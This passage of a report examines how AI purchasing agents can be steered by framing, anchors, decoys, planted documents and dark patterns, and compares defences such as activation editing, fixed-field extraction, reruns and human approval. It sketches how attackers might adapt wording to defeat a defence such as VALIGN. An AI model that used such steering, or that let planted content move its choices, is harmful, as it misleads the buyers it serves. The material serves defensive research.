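Other prompts appeared to make the problem much worse. Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively raised average flip rates to between 50.7% and 53.1%. With two options, unrelated answers would differ about half the time, so the prompt may simply have made the decisions erratic. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts also change how a model answers the original, unframed question.

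### Does the protection carry over to new framings?

Hwang and colleagues tested VALIGN on combinations of rewrites. In Llama, it lowered the flip rate from 28.1% to 15.7% for values combined with vividness, and from 30.6% to 12.8% for values combined with time. In a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it lowered the average flip rate from 86.1% to 38.2%. But these tests used the same three kinds of rewriting, so they don't show how the method would handle a new kind, such as a hardship story.

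One result suggests that the method might handle a new kind of framing badly. When the researchers left out the third step in Llama, value rewrites flipped only 11.9% of decisions, slightly fewer than with the full method. But compared with the untreated model, the flip rate rose from 30.2% to 45.6% for time rewrites and from 17.4% to 32.5% for vividness rewrites. The first two steps therefore made Llama more sensitive to time and vividness when the third step didn't remove the directions specific to those framings. They could also make it more sensitive to a framing that the researchers didn't include when choosing those directions.

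### Further training

Training a model to resist framing would change it permanently, so nobody would need to adjust its activations on each run. In consistency training, for example, a developer trains the model to give the same answer to a plain and a framed version of the same case. Huang and colleagues tried a similar approach with SynAnchors, fine-tuning two small models on the models' own unanchored answers, but it barely reduced anchoring.

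A larger and more varied set of examples might work better, but the developer would still have to decide which differences the model should ignore. Training on the "harmful ideology" example, for instance, would teach the model to disregard whether a post is harmful. The training set would also need cases where a changed fact should change the decision, like those in Chun and Elkins's test of hardship stories.

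### What the defences cost

A prompt adds little computation but can make an agent less useful. For example, GPT-5.1 completed few purchases when given WebDecept's rules. Asking for several estimates produces longer answers and can make simple calculations less accurate. Reasoning can require far more computation, as it did for GPT-5 in the prize game.

Editing activations needs little extra computing once someone has found the directions, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't normally have. The edits can also reduce the accuracy of the decisions they are meant to protect. On the role-conflict cases, VALIGN lowered Mistral's accuracy on value rewrites by 18.8 points, to 42.1%, and lowered Llama's accuracy on all three kinds of rewrite by 4.9 to 14.3 points. Qwen's accuracy rose by 1.2 to 16.5 points.

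### Attackers who adapt

None of these experiments tested a defence against an attacker who changed the content after seeing how the defended model responded. Lou and Sun used fixed predictions, Jhang used fixed problems, and Halimeh and colleagues studied ordinary shop features. Hwang and colleagues came closest, because each rewrite favoured the option the model had originally rejected, but they didn't search for new wordings that would defeat VALIGN.

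The results suggest what an attacker might try. A platform that knows its visitors reason at length could replace a preselected default with a satisfaction note. A seller could counter a buyer's low reference price with a higher one, since GPT-4's answers tended to fall between the two predictions. Against VALIGN, an attacker could look for wording that changes the activations in a direction the method doesn't remove.

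Repeated attempts also make a low flip rate less reassuring. If every new wording had an independent 13.2% chance of changing Llama's decision, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.132)¹⁰ ≈ 0.76.

The real figure would probably be lower, because some decisions won't change whatever the wording. But an attacker who can test ten versions of a page in private needs only one that works.

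## Changing how the decision is made

A seller who tests ten versions of a page to steer an agent gains only if the agent's choice depends on how the page is written. Without changing the model, an operator can reduce that dependence by splitting the decision into steps and controlling what the model reads at each one. Each step in the table blocks a different kind of steering.

| Step | What it blocks | Evidence |
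|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fair price before reading the seller's numbers | Anchors | Certain for the first estimate; experiments cover only a weaker version |
| Score each option separately | Decoys | Tested on models, but not with true decoys |
| Copy facts into fixed fields and choose from those | Changed wording and emotional material | Mostly argument; a related method worked on opinions and irrelevant text |
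| Apply a rule that the user fixed in advance | Too much weight on cues | Mostly argument; stated preferences had a strong effect in a mock shop |

### Estimating before reading the number

A typical language model writes one word at a time, and each word can depend only on the text before it. If the model writes an estimate before Alder's page enters its working text, the street number can't affect that estimate. Prompts and warnings can't guarantee this. But the number could still influence any later revision.

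Forensic laboratories use a similar procedure, called linear sequential unmasking. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because official investigators had found circular reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

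Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested a weaker version, in which everyone saw the anchor before answering but some saw background information before the anchor. On average, people's estimates were about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true figure when the anchor came first, and 68% when the background came first. In 12 older language models, an anchor also had less effect the later it appeared in an eight-sentence passage.

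An operator can leave out any number that has no bearing on the decision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower scores with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers didn't tell the models that the earlier score was random, so giving it some weight was reasonable.

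Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested two changes to GPT-4.1's prompt on one of the texts. The note lowered the text's score by 0.43 with the normal prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard earlier scores, and 0.63 with a request to reason step by step. The warning did help in a separate task, where GPT-4.1 classified messages after seeing a wrong label. Because neither change worked reliably, the researchers describe leaving out irrelevant information as the direct safeguard.

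The purchasing agent needs some facts about Alder's laptop to estimate its value. The operator could give a model the specifications, without the price or address, in a new conversation. If the model estimates $910 and the office manager has set a ceiling 5% above the estimate, the agent can pay up to about $955, whatever other numbers Alder's page contains.

### Scoring each option separately

If a model scores Alder's $940 laptop in a conversation that doesn't mention the $990 decoy, the decoy can't affect the score. The agent then picks the laptop with the highest score, so adding the decoy can't make the $940 laptop more likely to be picked. The procedure therefore guarantees regularity.

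Rajput and colleagues tested asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each category label instead of having it choose from a list. When Jev chose from a list, an added label typically shifted the log odds between the two leading answers by 0.20 to 0.52. With separate questions, the equivalent shift was no more than 0.02. But the label with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from a list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with a list.

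Scoring options separately may also make models less easily swayed by wording. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) had four open models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the answer each model had liked less to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

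Some of that stability may come from scores being too coarse to reflect small differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), responses scored separately tied in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although one response was better by the study's standard. Comparing the responses in those pairs directly identified the better one with 78.5% accuracy. An agent could therefore use separate scores to choose two finalists and directly compare only those. Alder's $990 laptop would probably not be one of the finalists.

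Models may need to score each item in a separate conversation. In *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged 21 items in a single conversation that included their own earlier answers. Their judgements shifted towards "no" overall, even though the conversation mixed items that deserved a "yes" with items that deserved a "no". However, adding up to 128 unrelated questions to a request barely changed Jev's answers.

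Scoring every option also forces the agent to read about each one. That might have helped Claude Opus 5, which often stopped searching too early in Xiao and Yu's test, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually went wrong even after opening the correct document.

A supplier can still exploit random variation in the scores. If Alder lists two laptops that are each as good as Birch's one laptop, and the scoring errors are independent and equally large, Alder will have the top score two thirds of the time. The operator could prevent this by letting each supplier enter only one laptop in the final comparison.

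### Copying facts into fixed fields

The operator can reduce the influence of wording and stories by having one model copy facts from each page into a table and basing the choice only on that table.

| Field | Alder | Birch | Alder's second laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $940 | $900 | $990 |
| Battery life | 14 hours | 11 hours | 12 hours |
| Repairs per 100 in the first year | 3 | Not stated | Not stated |

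"97 in 100 need no repair" and "3 in 100 need a repair" are both entered in the table as 3. The table has no field for the flood or the street address, so it omits them.

Shops already store many products as structured records. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, every page is generated from such a record, and the steering methods change only how the page presents it. Those methods would not affect an agent that chose from the complete records. An agent on the open web usually has to reconstruct the record from the page, and it can make mistakes in doing so.

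*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) is the closest test of this idea, though it is older and more general. It had a model rewrite its input without the irrelevant parts, then answer from the rewritten version. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this method beat ordinary prompting on factual questions, mathematics problems and long-form writing when the input contained opinions or irrelevant text. But the model decided what was relevant, whereas fixed fields define that before the model reads the page.

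An operator could instead filter out persuasive text. *SCI-Defense* (2026) has a model score product text on features such as piled-up endorsements and arguments that lead the reader to one choice, while letting plainly stated facts pass. Such a filter might catch a page full of expert praise, but it would probably let through Alder's address or a neutral description of a $990 laptop.

### Fixing the rule in advance

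The table doesn't settle how much battery life is worth. Suppose the office manager decides, before the agent opens either page, that each hour is worth $10 per laptop. An ordinary program can then compute

adjusted price = price − $10 × hours of battery life.

Alder's laptop comes to 940 − 140 = $800, Birch's to 900 − 110 = $790, and the decoy to 990 − 120 = $870. Birch wins by $10 per laptop. If the agent had set the value of an hour itself after reading Alder's page, it could have justified buying from Alder with any figure above $13.33 an hour.

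The rule can also limit a cue instead of ignoring it. The manager might let evidence of popularity count for at most $5 per laptop. With the full $5, Alder's adjusted price would be $795, and Alder would still lose. Without a limit, the cue could count for far more. Buecheler and colleagues found that for GPT-4o such a claim was equivalent to 12.9% of the price, which would be about $121 on Alder's laptop.

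Cherep and colleagues showed that a stated preference can nearly eliminate the effect of sellers' phrases, but the model still made the choice. *MACS* (2026), a design for a shopping assistant, goes further by turning the user's budget, excluded brands and required specifications into fixed fields and enforcing them as hard constraints. However, a "merchant agent" enforces them, and it can relax lower-priority constraints when necessary. An office manager would want a program on the buyer's side to apply the rule.

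The quality of a fixed rule depends on the manager's judgement. If the manager valued each hour of battery life at $15 instead of $10, Alder would win by $5 per laptop. Sellers who know the rule can also tailor their figures to it, such as by measuring battery life with the screen at its dimmest, so the rule should specify how to measure each quantity. If Alder's page gives a good reason to value battery life more, the agent should bring it to the manager rather than change the rule on its own.

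### What can still go wrong

The model that fills in the table still reads the whole page, including the flood story. Filling in the table is probably safer than choosing a supplier, because most fields have a correct answer. But if Alder writes "up to 14 hours", the model must decide whether to enter 14, and friendly text around the claim might influence it. The operator could require an exact quotation for every entry and have a program check that the quotation is on the page. This check would catch a value the model invented, but not a false one that Alder published.

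Fixed fields can also lose useful facts, such as a customer's report of overheating. Adding a field for "anything else that matters" would keep the report but would give Alder a place for its story. A reasonable compromise is to send such notes to the office manager and keep them out of the automatic score.

None of these steps removes facts that are true but selective. Alder may publish its first-year repair rate because its second-year rate is terrible. A table with a field for each rate would at least show that the second is missing, provided that the model filling it in doesn't guess. *AutoPKG* (2026), a system for building product databases, instructs a model to strip out marketing language when it identifies a type of product, and to return nothing if it lacks evidence. The second rule would also suit repair rates.

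The rule must then define how to score a blank. If a blank counts as average, a seller with bad figures gains by leaving them out. If it counts as poor, sellers have a reason to disclose, but a small supplier that never collected the figures is penalized too. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which a buyer's agent can request and pay for a single missing fact in a standard format. The agent could buy Alder's second-year repair rate there.

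Supplying the right evidence helps but may not be enough. *Poisoned into Action* (Wu, Chang and Yan, 2026) tested Jev on choices such as whether to release a document or escalate a security incident. Each task included a code that Jev could interpret only with a reference document. When the text contained a false interpretation of the code and no correct reference, Jev took the wrong action in 119 of 120 runs. Adding the correct reference reduced this to 55.

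### Rerunning the decision without a cue

An operator who suspects that a passage is steering the agent can remove it and run the decision again. A single rerun may reveal nothing. Suppose Alder wins 90% of runs with the "10,000 customers" sentence and 50% without it. The chance that one run of each gives different winners is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

If the sentence had no effect and Alder won 50% of runs either way, the chance would be

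0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Two single runs therefore disagree half the time whether the sentence has a large effect or none.

Repeated runs solve the problem. With 25 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.117,

so the 40-point gap is about 3.4 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Smaller effects need many more runs. A rise from 50% to 60% would be only 0.7 standard errors with 25 runs of each version, and it would take nearly 600 of each to make it as clear as the 40-point gap.

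Wu, Chang and Yan tested a safeguard that reran the decision once for each low-trust source whose documents Jev had seen. Before each rerun, their program removed everything from that source and searched again. It acted only if every rerun matched the original decision. The researchers ran 20 tasks three times each, with and without a pair of planted documents.

| Documents | Safeguard | Correct actions | Wrong actions | No action |
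|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Original | 44 | 0 | 16 |
| Clean | Corrected | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| Planted | None | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Planted | Original or corrected | 49 | 0 | 11 |

The safeguard stopped the only wrong action but also blocked ten correct ones. With clean documents, 12 of the 16 refusals happened because the program was mistakenly designed to refuse when there was no low-trust source to remove. Correcting this didn't change the results with planted documents. One error is far too few to show how well the method protects an agent. The planted text also contained a false interpretation, not just framing.

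Single reruns suited these tasks better than they would the laptop choice. Without planted documents, Jev chose the right action in all 60 runs, so any disagreement was informative. The choice between Alder and Birch is close enough that the winner may change between runs even without planted documents.

Other systems use reruns to look for injected instructions. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's step with the user's request masked and checks whether outside content still produces the same action. Alder's flood story would probably pass this test, because it gives the agent nothing to do unless the user has asked for a laptop.

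If the operator already knows that a passage is irrelevant, the agent can decide without it, and there is little reason to compare its choices with and without the passage before each purchase. Reruns are more useful for finding out which passages affect the choice and for checking whether a defence works. The operator should also try removing a neutral passage of similar length, to check whether shortening the page is enough to change the choice.

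### A person watching the agent

Many agents ask a person to approve important actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this protects users. Twenty-two people each did eight web tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing eight others. Each of the 16 tasks contained one dark pattern. Participants could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

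In an earlier phase without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table shows how often people avoided eight of the patterns.

| Pattern | People alone | People watching Operator | Operator in the earlier phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 83% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Scarcity or popularity claims | 91% | 100% | Avoided it |
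| Claims about what others do | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |
| Preselected settings | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced disclosure | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |

According to the paper's text, oversight led to improvements in 14 of 16 tasks, but its results show ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Tran reports in *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online* that people fell for the patterns more often when supervising, which contradicts most of these figures. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so one person's choice changes it by about 9 percentage points.

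The comparison also counts Operator's own good choices as the supervisors' successes. Supervised runs were least likely to avoid the five patterns that had made Operator stop and ask, so supervision seems to have been weakest where the agent most needed a person's judgement. Some of the improvement came from people ending a task when Operator did something unexpected, so they avoided the pattern but didn't get what they wanted.

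Oversight introduced its own weaknesses. Participants tended to watch only the path the agent had chosen, and one said they hadn't seen the other products. When overseeing the agent, participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of responses, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Eight described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Participants were also frustrated when Operator picked one of several reasonable options without asking them.

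This narrow attention is a serious problem with framing content, because the order itself looks normal. Tang, Chen and colleagues recommend that a request for approval show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which manipulative cues it flagged or ignored. For the laptop order, the request could show the table of facts, the manager's rule and the three adjusted prices, with a link to anything the extracting model left out. The researchers didn't test whether showing this information would improve people's decisions.

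### Audits and limits

Before letting an agent buy anything, the operator can run invariance tests on the whole procedure. The tests should include products that are nearly tied under the user's rule, and pages where a change to a relevant fact should change the agent's choice. An audit of 20 product pairs, with 25 runs of each of two versions per pair, needs 1,000 runs. With that many runs, an average shift of 10 percentage points from an even split would be about three standard errors. The operator should repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

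Spending limits cap the damage from a bad decision but rarely catch a slanted one. Forty laptops cost $37,600 from Alder and $36,000 from Birch, so a $40,000 limit would allow either order. By the manager's rule, wrongly choosing Alder would waste only $400. The operator also needs a limit over time, because an agent that repeats a $400 mistake every week will waste more than $20,000 a year.

Tang, Chen and colleagues argue that people should keep control of high-stakes actions, such as disclosing personal data or accepting legal terms. Asking for approval every time would undo much of the benefit of using an agent, and Wang, Li and colleagues note that defences involving a person add delay. The agent could instead ask only when the options are close. For example, it could buy without asking when one laptop wins by more than $15 after the adjustment, and ask the manager otherwise. For small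 orders, it could buy the cheaper laptop when the options are close, so Alder could win those orders only by cutting its price.
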